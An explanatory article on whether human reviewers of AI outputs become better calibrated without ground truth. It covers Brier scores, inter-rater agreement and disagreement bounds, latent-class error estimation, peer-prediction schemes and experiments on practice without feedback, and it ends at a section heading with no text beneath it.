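# Does Repeated Review of AI Outputs Improve Human Calibration Without Ground Truth?

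## What does it mean for a reviewer of AI outputs to be well calibrated?

Many people now review AI outputs as their job. A reviewer reads a summary, a diagnosis or a piece of code and accepts or rejects it. In much of this work, nobody tells the reviewer which verdicts were right. After some months, the reviewer may have given thousands of verdicts and will have a settled but untested sense of how often they are right.

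A reviewer of AI outputs is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches the share of their judgments that prove correct at that confidence. For example, nine in ten of the verdicts they give with 90% confidence are correct, as are six in ten of those they give with 60% confidence. Whether practice improves calibration when nobody tells reviewers which verdicts were correct is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one measures.

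To say that judgments "turn out right" presupposes ground truth, which is the correct answer as established by a source independent of both the reviewer and the AI under review. A second look by the same reviewer does not count, and neither does asking the same model to check itself. Overconfidence is the amount by which a person's average confidence exceeds their average accuracy, measured against ground truth. If their average confidence is below their average accuracy, they are underconfident. Resolution is how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgments from their wrong ones.

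Calibration is of little use without resolution, the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. If 5% of reviewed outputs are faulty, a reviewer who accepts every output with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated but catches no errors.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the usual way to combine calibration and resolution in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is right and the outcome, counted as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and somebody who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

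The score splits into three parts. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, apply the split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, to people's confidence in their own answers:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Computing the parts starts with sorting the verdicts into groups by stated confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct verdicts, with each group weighted by its size. Despite the name, it measures calibration error, so a high value is bad. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of correct verdicts and the overall share, weighted the same way. Uncertainty is overall accuracy times one minus overall accuracy, so it does not depend on stated confidence.

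Suppose a reviewer gives 100 verdicts, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%. Someone with an answer key finds that 42 verdicts in the first group and 24 in the second are correct.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Adds to reliability | Adds to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.70)² = 0.024 | 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.66)² = 0.00096 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0 | 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.66)² = 0.00144 |
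| All | 100 | 66 | 66% | 0.024 | 0.0024 |

The reviewer's mean confidence is 78% and their accuracy is 66%, so they are overconfident by 12 points. The uncertainty term is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.024 − 0.0024 + 0.2244 = 0.246, which is barely better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time.

If the same reviewer writes 70% wherever they used to write 90%, reliability drops to zero and the Brier score to 0.222, so the reviewer is perfectly calibrated by the definition above. Resolution stays at 0.0024, because the same 60 verdicts are still in one group and the same 40 in the other. The reviewer catches no error they missed before, and 18 of the 34 wrong verdicts are still among those they feel surer about. Resolution can at most equal uncertainty, and here it is about 1% of that maximum, so the reviewer's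 confidence barely separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Choosing 70% also required the answer key. The reviewer's own log records 60 verdicts at 90% but not how many were right, and reviews alone cannot in general supply that count.

Something close to this restatement happened in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They began with a reliability of about 0.065 and a resolution of about 0.05, so they were worse calibrated than the reviewer in the example but much better at telling cases apart. One group then practised with an AI that displayed cautious probabilities. In a later test without the AI, that group's calibration error had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041. Its resolution rose slightly, but not credibly more than in the groups whose calibration had not changed. The paper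 attributes a considerable part of the calibration gain to a general shift away from extreme answers. The two skills can also differ in AI models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports datasets on which a model's confidence does little to separate its correct predictions from its incorrect ones, and notes that such a model can still be well calibrated on average.

People tend to be overconfident on hard judgments and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Baranski and Petrusic also found it in simple visual comparisons. A reviewer's measured overconfidence can therefore shrink over time because the outputs became easier to judge, even if the reviewer has not changed.

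### Three quantities that studies measure

Research on people working with AI uses terms like "calibration" and "trust" for at least three different things. One is a person's confidence in their own verdict ("I am 80% sure this answer is wrong"). Another is their estimate of the AI's accuracy ("this system gets about nine in ten right"). The third is reliance, a behaviour measured by how often the person adopts the AI's answer, especially after first disagreeing with it. In most of this literature, trust is an attitude that researchers measure by questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues for measuring reliance separately, since someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

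A reviewer can do well on one of the three and badly on another. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials, despite receiving feedback. In another, on human advisors, participants' estimates of how often each advisor erred tracked the advisors' actual records, but their reliance did not. Researchers looking only at the estimates would have considered these participants good judges of the advisor, while looking only at the choices would have suggested that the participants had learned nothing.

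Researchers can also study how well people estimate an AI's accuracy without involving their own verdicts. *Learning to Trust* (2026) asked participants to predict whether an AI was right from its stated confidence and gave them immediate feedback. Participants could succeed only by learning the AI's pattern. A good score is therefore evidence that someone can predict when the AI is right, but it doesn't show whether they know when their own judgment is sound.

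Making people's self-confidence better calibrated may only partly improve how they rely on AI advice. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of bringing people's self-confidence into line with their accuracy on a prediction task. Asking people to consider why they might be wrong worked, as did showing them how their confidence compared with their results. In a follow-up study with AI advice, calibrated participants rejected correct advice less often (less under-reliance) but accepted wrong advice about as often as before (over-reliance). This improvement is the less useful of the two for a reviewer, whose job is to catch faulty outputs.

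### Kinds of feedback

Experiments "with feedback" differ from one another as much as experiments on "calibration" do. With outcome feedback, people learn whether a particular judgment was correct. With calibration feedback, they learn how their confidence compared with their accuracy over many judgments, for example that they were right 70% of the time when they said 90%.

Outcome feedback gives learners the information they need to improve their calibration, but they have to tally it themselves. A single wrong verdict at 90% confidence doesn't indicate miscalibration, since one in ten such verdicts should be wrong. Only a tally would show that three in ten were wrong, and few people keep one. This may be part of why Baranski and Petrusic found that feedback after every trial, on difficult visual comparisons, improved resolution but not calibration. Calibration feedback provides the tally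 but requires many marked items, often 100 or more to estimate one person's miscalibration, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*.

Both kinds require ground truth, but reviewers can check whether they agree with colleagues without it. This makes agreement easy to obtain, and it is common in workplaces. However, agreement can result from shared error, a mistake that two judges make on the same item for the same reason. If two reviewers both mistake a fluent but invented citation for a real one, their agreement gives each a reason to feel more confident. The same can happen between a reviewer and the AI. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the judges' mistakes are independent, and the judges cannot tell from their agreement alone whether they are.

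In the remaining case, reviewers get no feedback of any kind. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory, and it is how many reviewers normally work.

### Why ground truth is missing

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known too late, or only for some cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags it. The closest thing to a known outcome was a later scan. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, radiologist and AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of later scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may still have been right, because a clot can dissolve between scans. Patients who get a second scan are also unlikely to be typical, so the 54% may not apply to the other disagreements.

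In other work a correct answer exists but is hard to establish. Checking a diagnosis or a legal argument takes at least one person as expert as the reviewer, and often several. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, scores 227 radiologists against the average opinion of five expert radiologists. This is a sensible stand-in for the truth, but a radiologist who sees something the panel missed is marked wrong. An employer can reduce the checking by mixing gold items, which have known correct answers, in with the ordinary ones, though somebody still has to establish those answers first.

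Reviewers often judge questions with no settled answer, such as whether a reply is tactful, whether a story is good, or which of two pieces of advice is wiser. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. Calibration in the strict sense does not apply to such verdicts. A reviewer can still be well or badly calibrated about how many other readers would agree, but that is a different question from whether the reply was good.

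### What good calibration is worth

The best evidence that calibration is useful comes from a task that researchers chose because the correct answers were known. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) had 732 people look at 160 photographs and state the probability that the person in each was over 21. Nobody received feedback. A randomly chosen 493 participants saw an AI's probability beside half the photographs, and the other 239 worked without AI. The researchers used the photographs that everyone judged unaided to measure each person's ability (the share they got right) and calibration (the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy, in either direction, where smaller is better).

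Without AI help, 79.5% of people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. AI help raised accuracy by 6.9 points from a base of 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.4 points more, about a fifth of the average gain. People with low ability who knew their ability was low gained the most, nearly 10 points.

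Overconfident reviewers override the AI when it is right, and underconfident reviewers follow it when it is wrong. This fits the data, in which more confident participants did worse on photographs where the AI was correct and less confident participants did worse on those where it was wrong. The AI alone outperformed about 94% of unaided participants, yet 68% of those who had its help scored lower than they would have by copying its answers.

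Caplin and colleagues also simulated how participants would perform if they were perfectly calibrated. In the simulation, the AI's help narrowed the accuracy gap between stronger and weaker performers by 61%, compared with 34% for the actual participants. Without the AI, perfect calibration barely changed the gap. This agrees with the worked example, where lowering the stated confidence from 90% to 70% corrected no verdicts. Calibration starts to help when a reviewer has a second opinion and must choose between it and their own.

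This result may not be causal, because the experimenters randomized the AI's help but not people's calibration. Well-calibrated people may differ from others in ways that also make them better at using advice, although adding scores from a test of general reasoning to the analysis left the estimate almost unchanged. The simulation assumes that people whose calibration had been corrected would behave like people who were already well calibrated, and the paper leaves to future work whether calibration can be trained for this purpose. The calibration measure is also coarse. It compares two averages, so a person who is overconfident on some photographs and equally underconfident on others gets a perfect score.

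There is some evidence for that last worry among professionals. Martin, who also co-wrote the NBER paper, repeated the analysis on the 227 radiologists and found a similar association. Radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more from AI, in a group whose average gain was only 0.52. With a finer measure, which compares stated probabilities with the reference diagnoses in ten bands, the estimate fell to 0.36 and Martin could no longer distinguish it from zero.

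The radiologists' data come from an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average. They attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and treating it as independent of what they had seen themselves. A reviewer who knew their own accuracy precisely could still make the second mistake, counting the AI's agreement as independent evidence when both had relied on the same shadow on the film.

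## Can the reviews themselves show how often reviewers are wrong?

Suppose a reviewer accepts 80 AI outputs, each with 90% confidence. If 72 of them are sound, 90% of the verdicts are correct and the reviewer is perfectly calibrated. If only 56 are sound, 70% are correct and the reviewer is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The review log is the same in both cases because it doesn't record whether the outputs are sound, so no analysis of the log alone can show which case is true.

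A longer log has the same problem. After 8,000 acceptances at 90%, either 7,200 or 5,600 may be correct.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) counts how many possibilities a log rules out for a yes-or-no test of 10 questions. Before anyone sees the test-taker's answers, there are 286 possible combinations of how many true answers are "yes" and how many answers of each type the test-taker gets right. If the test-taker answered "yes" four times and "no" six times, 35 combinations remain, because zero to four of the yeses and zero to six of the noes could be correct. For the reviewer above, the same method gives 176,851 combinations before the log and 81 × 21 = 1,701 after it. The log eliminates 99% of the combinations, but the remaining ones still include every score from 0 to 100 correct.

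### The reviewer's own expectation

If asked how many of the 80 accepted outputs were sound, this reviewer would probably say about 72, which only expresses the stated confidence of 0.9 as a count (80 × 0.9 = 72).

A statistical theorem can make this expectation look better founded than it is. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers a forecaster who each day gives a probability of rain for the next day and then learns whether it rained. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability and they update them accordingly. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must expect to be well calibrated on any set of days selected by a rule that uses only what they knew when making each forecast, such as all days with a forecast near 30%. Specifically, they must be certain that, if the set grows without limit, the gap between the average forecast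 and the share of rainy days will shrink to zero.

The proof treats the forecasts as a series of fair bets. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, each forecast's error is zero on average, so the errors should cancel out over many days. But the theorem doesn't require those probabilities to match the weather. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane gives the example of somebody who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person is coherent and expects perfect calibration. Good and bad forecasters both expect this, so the expectation is no evidence that a forecaster is good.

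Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster must rule out miscalibration in advance, even though real forecasters are rarely well calibrated. He advised forecasters to treat their own probabilities as tentatively as those of a statistical system and to revise them when the record looks bad, although he thought such revision was incoherent. He doubted that any coherent set of beliefs could correct itself from its own calibration record, and Oakes (1985) showed that none can.

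Dawid's theorem does not cover reviewers who get no feedback, because it assumes that the forecaster learns every outcome. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explained in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without feedback, a coherent person expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent, so that learning one outcome would not change their probability for the next. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argued that people who are unsure of their own calibration never see two events as independent. If a reviewer suspects that their 90% verdicts may really be 70% verdicts, finding one of them wrong should make them doubt the others. A coherent reviewer without feedback can therefore be certain of being calibrated only if they had already ruled out being miscalibrated.

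### What agreement between two reviewers shows

A second reviewer judges the same 100 outputs and agrees with the first on 82 of them. People readily take agreement as a sign that they are right, and under certain assumptions it is. If both reviewers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, an accuracy of 90% produces 82% agreement, because they are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

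Without independence, the same 82% fits a very different pair:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 61% |
| Only the first right | 9% | 9% |
| Only the second right | 9% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 21% |
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Accuracy of each | 90% | 70% |

If every reviewer states 90% confidence on every item, the pair with independent errors is well calibrated and the pair with shared errors is overconfident by 20 points. Knowing that errors are independent is still not enough to infer accuracy from agreement, because two such reviewers who are each right only 10% of the time also agree on 82% of items. We must also assume that the reviewers do better than chance.

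Recent work on AI judges, language models that grade other AI systems' outputs, shows how much agreement can differ from accuracy. Researchers can run the same judges with and without the correct answers, which would be expensive with people. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six judges graded how AI agents used software tools. Pairs of judges agreed on 92.6% of verdicts without reference answers and on only 79.1% with them. An organisation that tracked only agreement would have concluded that the reference answers made the judges worse. The paper attributes the higher agreement without reference answers to the prompt, which pushed verdicts closer together, rather than to genuine consensus.

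Shared error also has recognisable sources. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked four main judge models to find the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with the two older OpenAI models. One pair tended to place the failure early and flag decoys, while the other placed it late or declined to answer. The paper concludes that the four models amount to two opinions with different biases, and that agreement overstates reliability unless it is computed across model families. Human reviewers trained on the same guidelines may resemble one such family, though how closely is unknown.

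### What disagreement proves

Disagreement is more informative because it sets a minimum for the reviewers' average error rate. If two reviewers give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on an item with one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a fraction D of the items, their error rates must add up to at least D, so their average error rate is at least D/2. The reviewers who disagreed on 18% of outputs have an average error rate of at least 9%.

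The bound does not assume independence. It also holds when there are more than two possible verdicts, since two people who give different answers cannot both be right. It applies to one reviewer who judges the same items twice as well. If the reviewer changes 14 of 100 verdicts on the second pass, their error rate averaged over the two passes is at least 7%.

Disagreement between reviewers is sometimes enough to prove overconfidence without ground truth. Suppose the two reviewers who disagreed on 18% of outputs had stated an average confidence of 95%. Their average accuracy can be at most 91%, so as a pair they are overconfident by at least 4 points. If they had stated 90%, the same disagreement would not prove overconfidence, because their accuracy could be that high. Reviews can therefore reveal some miscalibration, but they can never show that a reviewer is well calibrated.

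Corrada-Emmanuel uses this kind of reasoning to build what he calls no-knowledge alarms. If an employer requires every reviewer to be at least 95% accurate, two reviewers who meet that standard can disagree on at most 10% of items. A pair that disagrees on 18% must therefore include at least one reviewer who falls short. He compares the result to a smoke alarm, which cannot identify the cause, because the employer doesn't know which reviewer fell short or on which items.

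The upper limit on error is nearly useless by comparison. If two reviews give different yes-or-no verdicts on 18% of items, one of the two must be right on each disputed item, so the average error rate is at most 91%. Two reviewers who always agree, or one who never changes their mind, may be wrong every time.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that an AI judge graded 2,160 runs of AI agents on a customer-service benchmark twice and gave the same verdict on 98.2% of them. At least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, so the judge's error rate across the two gradings is at least 0.9%. But the judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs, so the average of their two error rates is at least 21.9%. The benchmark's scoring may be responsible for much of that. Still, a judge can be wrong far more often than its consistency suggests.

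Human reviewers often disagree enough to imply a sizeable error rate. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that human experts agree about 80% of the time in MT-Bench, a widely used set of human comparisons between chatbot answers. If each comparison has one correct verdict, the experts are wrong at least 10% of the time on average. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), pairs of human evaluators assessing the work of AI coding agents disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of their judgments, so their average error rate was at least 5% to 15%, depending on the pair. *Agent-as-a-Judge* also notes that some disagreements reflect different ways of resolving an ambiguous requirement. Neither evaluator need be wrong in those cases, so the D/2 bound doesn't apply to them.

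### Estimating error rates with a statistical model

Statisticians have tried to get more than a bound from such data. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates when nobody knows the patients' true state. It uses a latent-class model, in which each item has a true class (for AI outputs, faulty or sound) that nobody observes.

When applied to reviewers, the method starts with a provisional answer for each output, such as the majority verdict. It treats these answers as correct and calculates each reviewer's error rates and the prevalence, the share of outputs that are faulty. It then estimates how likely each output is to be faulty, giving more weight to the reviewers who appeared more accurate. It uses these probabilities to recalculate the error rates, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

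The verdicts of two reviewers alone cannot show how often each is wrong, because there are more unknowns than independent observations. Each reviewer has two unknown rates: sensitivity, the share of faulty outputs they reject, and specificity, the share of sound outputs they accept. Prevalence, the share of all outputs that are faulty, is the fifth unknown. The two reviewers can produce four patterns of verdicts (both reject, both accept, and two ways of splitting), but the shares of the four patterns add up to 100%, so only three are independent.

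| Reviewers | Batches of outputs | Free observed frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

With a third reviewer, there are as many observed frequencies as unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter found another way to achieve this match, by having the same two reviewers judge two batches with different prevalence. The second batch adds three frequencies and only one unknown, its prevalence. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, a study of tests for a tapeworm, gives their general rule that R tests (here, reviewers) require at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations (batches). For R = 1 the denominator is zero, so no number of batches is enough for a reviewer working alone.

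The two-batch design rests on three assumptions, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists for a pair of blood tests. Prevalence must differ between the batches. Each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. And the tests must be conditionally independent, meaning that among items of the same true class, one test's result carries no information about the other's. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for prevalence, the probability that two reviewers both reject an output is then

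Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

The first term covers faulty outputs that both reviewers reject, and the second covers sound outputs that both reject. Conditional independence justifies multiplying the reviewers' rates within each term.

Shared error breaks this assumption, and the reviews may not show it. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are faulty. Ten of the faulty outputs and 10 of the 80 sound ones are awkwardly written, and the rest are fluent. Three reviewers who never talk to each other all react to the writing. Each independently rejects 90% of the awkward outputs and 10% of the fluent ones.

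Given enough outputs in these proportions, the model will estimate a prevalence of 20%, and a sensitivity and specificity of 90% for every reviewer. It fits the verdicts perfectly because three reviewers who were 90% accurate at detecting faults would produce the same patterns. In fact, each reviewer rejects 10 of the 20 faulty outputs, a sensitivity of 50%, and accepts 64 of the 80 sound ones, a specificity of 80%. Their accuracy is therefore 74%. If they state 90% confidence, the model makes them look perfectly calibrated when they are overconfident by 16 points. Adding reviewers with the same habit would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

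*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that near-independence may arise among advisers who have not communicated, or among methods that draw on different sources of information. The reviewers in the example have not communicated, but they all use the same clue, so having different sources matters more here. Like a shared clue, variation in difficulty can make reviewers' errors correlated. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that medical tests often measure the same biomarker, or all become more sensitive as the disease gets more severe. Similarly, all reviewers catch blatant errors in AI outputs more easily than subtle ones.

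One can add terms to the model for errors that reviewers share, but with three reviewers the model already uses all seven frequencies. Four reviewers leave six to spare, but there are twelve possible dependences between pairs alone, one for each of the six pairs in each of the two classes. The verdicts cannot determine which of these to leave out, so the analyst must decide, ideally from knowledge of how the reviewers work. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* notes that ignoring such dependences can bias the estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. Veterinary researchers use these models routinely, and international standards for validating animal tests recommend them. Even so, *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, on a bacterium that infects pigs, says the key caveat is that the estimates depend on the chosen model.

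The approach can work well in favourable conditions. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) estimated the accuracy of groups of automatic classifiers on four real data sets and came within a few percent of the true values, without using any correct answers. The method used logical constraints between questions as well as agreement between classifiers. If nothing can be both a city and an animal, a classifier that labels something as both has made at least one error. An employer can use similar constraints to check reviewers. A reviewer who accepts one summary dating an event to 2019 and another dating the same event to 2021 has made a mistake, even if other reviewers agree with them. But constraints only catch errors that lead to contradictions, and the researchers needed the correct answers to find out that their estimates were close.

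### Asking reviewers what others will say

Another group of methods asks people for more than a verdict, or pays them according to how their verdict relates to other people's.

The simplest scheme would pay reviewers for matching a colleague, but reviewers can lose money under it by reporting honestly. Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty and every reviewer has 90% sensitivity and specificity, with independent errors. Most apparent faults are false alarms at this prevalence, so a reviewer who believes they have found one should expect a colleague to reject the same output only 36% of the time. The reviewer would therefore expect to earn more by accepting the output.

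Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, fixes this by converting each verdict into a forecast of the colleague's verdict. In the example, "reject" becomes a forecast of 36% that the colleague rejects, and "accept" becomes a forecast of 10%. The scheme pays reviewers for the accuracy of these forecasts, measured by a rule such as the Brier score. A reviewer then earns the most on average by reporting what they think, provided that colleagues do the same. If colleagues accept everything without looking, a reviewer earns the most by accepting everything too.

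To compute 36% and 10%, the organiser has to know the prevalence and the reviewers' error rates, and the reviewers must share these beliefs. Anyone who already knew the error rates would not need to infer them from the reviews.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, removes part of this requirement. Respondents must still start from common beliefs, but the organiser doesn't need to know them. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share (a geometric average in the full scheme), and respondents get a separate reward for predicting well. If 30% of people call an output faulty when the average prediction was 20%, that answer scores log(1.5), which is positive, while "sound" scores log(0.70/0.80), which is negative. Honesty raises a respondent's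 expected score because people treat their own view as some evidence of what others think, so those who hold a view expect it to be more common than the group predicts.

Both schemes reward honest answers, which may still be wrong. Three reviewers who honestly mistake awkward writing for error would collect their full payment.

A later method is designed to find the correct answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would answer. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who knew this also expected to be outvoted. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. In this case it was "no", which was correct.

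The paper also proves that votes and confidence cannot do the same job, even with an unlimited number of ideal reasoners. Its example is a stronger version of the two cases at the start of this section. In a simple model of the Philadelphia question and another of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), the votes and confidence are identical:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
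| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The predictions, shown here as averages over all voters, distinguish the questions. "Yes" got fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more than predicted for Columbia.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items whose answers they knew, including state capitals, trivia, market prices of artworks and skin lesions that dermatologists judged from photographs. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall. On the 290 items for which participants had also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The reduction relative to majority vote ranged from 48% on capitals to 14% on trivia. The capitals test suited the method because every question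 named the state's most populous city, a tempting wrong answer that a knowledgeable minority could reject. On most of the trivia questions, participants predicted something close to an even split, which left the method little room to improve on majority vote.

The method's guarantee assumes that there are very many respondents, that they know how votes would be distributed if each answer were true, and that their private evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed. The paper argues that the method tolerates some departures from these assumptions. It also states that the method can only find the answer that best fits the available evidence, which may be wrong if that evidence is misleading. In AI review, the method might help when one reviewer in five has looked up an invented citation and expects the others to have missed it. If no reviewer has looked it up, there is no informed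 minority to find.

### Do calibration meetings make raters more accurate?

Organisations that employ raters often hold calibration meetings, where raters compare their verdicts on the same items and settle their differences. These meetings reliably produce agreement but, despite their name, don't require anyone to compare raters' confidence with their accuracy.

The two reviewers with independent errors, each right 90% of the time, disagree on 18 of 100 items. If they meet and settle on a joint verdict for every item, agreement rises from 82% to 100%, but accuracy depends on how they resolve the disputes. If the better argument always wins, the joint verdicts are 99% correct. If they toss a coin for each dispute, accuracy stays at about 90%. Always deferring to the more senior reviewer also leaves it at 90%, because each reviewer was right on 9 of the 18. If the more forceful reviewer wins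 each dispute and is wrong every time, accuracy falls to 81%.

The reviewers with shared errors can reach at most 79%, because they agree on the 21 items that both got wrong and so never discuss them.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* compares three human evaluators' judgments with the consensus they reached after discussion, but it has no answer key. Their majority vote was closer to the consensus than any individual's judgments were, and one evaluator departed from the consensus on 23.77% of judgments about one of the coding agents. According to the paper, the consensus should be nearer the truth than any individual's judgments, though some error probably remains. This is plausible, since a colleague can point out an oversight that is obvious once mentioned. But the majority vote and the consensus came from the same three people, so the two would have been close even if discussion had only led the dissenter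 to agree with the other two.

Meetings can also change how raters judge later items. If the raters settle on a correct rule, such as "check that each cited paper exists", their accuracy should improve. If the rule is wrong, they will all make the same mistake, and their agreement on later items will be higher but weaker evidence that they are right. To find out which happened, the organisation would have to compare verdicts from before and after the meeting with known answers, for example on gold items.

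## Does practice without feedback improve people's confidence judgments?

A log of reviews can't show how often a reviewer is right, but reviewers also know which outputs they struggled with and when they guessed. With practice, they might learn from this how confident to be in their verdicts. Psychologists have tested whether people learn this, using tasks where the experimenter knows the correct answers and can withhold them. The participants judged paintings, X-rays, trivia answers and their own memory rather than AI outputs.

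The results differ by task. People who start out overconfident have mostly stayed overconfident after practice alone, and some became more so. But on several memory tasks, people's judgments of their own performance improved without feedback.

### Confidence can rise faster than accuracy

In 1965, the psychologist Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and psychology students increasing amounts of information about a man named Joseph Kidd. He asked them difficult questions about Kidd and had them state the probability that each answer was correct. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reports that these probabilities roughly matched accuracy when participants had read only a little. As they read more, their confidence rose but their accuracy barely did, so they became overconfident. Because participants kept learning about a single case, they resemble a reviewer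 who keeps rereading one long output more than one who moves on to the next.

Paese and Sniezek (1991) had people predict how professional baseball players would perform and gave them no feedback. Their confidence rose with practice, but their accuracy did not. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, suggest that participants assumed they must be improving because they were practising. Someone who has reviewed a thousand AI outputs could easily assume the same.

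Real learning can also leave people more overconfident. Stone and Opel separated practice, knowledge and feedback in an experiment with 84 students who had never taken a course in art history. Everyone looked at 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students then spent 45 minutes in one of three randomly assigned groups:

- 25 did an unrelated task.
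- 30 heard a lecture on the features of each period and took notes that they could keep.
- 29 received calibration feedback, a graph of their own confidence against their accuracy, with a few minutes of individual advice.

Everyone then judged 100 new slides. Half the slides in each set were hard and half were easy, according to an earlier test on other students.

| Before → after | Unrelated task | Lecture | Calibration feedback |
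|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 16.8 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 10.6 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.9 → 2.3 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.2 → −2.2 |
| Accuracy, hard slides | 58% → 60% | 57% → 71% | 56% → 58% |
| Accuracy, easy slides | 75% → 79% | 74% → 81% | 73% → 75% |
| Resolution, hard slides | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Resolution, easy slides | 0.112 → 0.135 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.106 → 0.116 |

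The lecture improved accuracy and resolution, especially on hard slides. But on easy slides, confidence rose by about twice as much as accuracy, and overconfidence almost tripled. Stone and Opel consider this a reasonable mistake, because the students knew they had learned something but couldn't tell how much, and guessed too high. Training reviewers to recognise typical faults in AI outputs could also make them more overconfident if nobody then shows them how many faults they still miss.

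In the group that did the unrelated task, and so had only practice, overconfidence fell by 2 to 3 points, which Stone and Opel could not distinguish from no change. The group's resolution and accuracy improved on easy slides but not on hard ones. Making a hundred judgments may have helped these students tell the periods apart, or the second set of easy slides may have been slightly easier than the first.

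Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence on both kinds of slide but did not improve resolution. The students did this mostly by avoiding answers of 0% and 100%, as the experimenters had advised. They had learned to report less extreme confidence, like the reviewer who writes 70% instead of 90%. The advantage over practice alone was modest, barely reaching statistical significance on hard slides (p = 0.05) and not significant on easy ones (p = 0.21).

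### Most of the benefit comes from the first feedback

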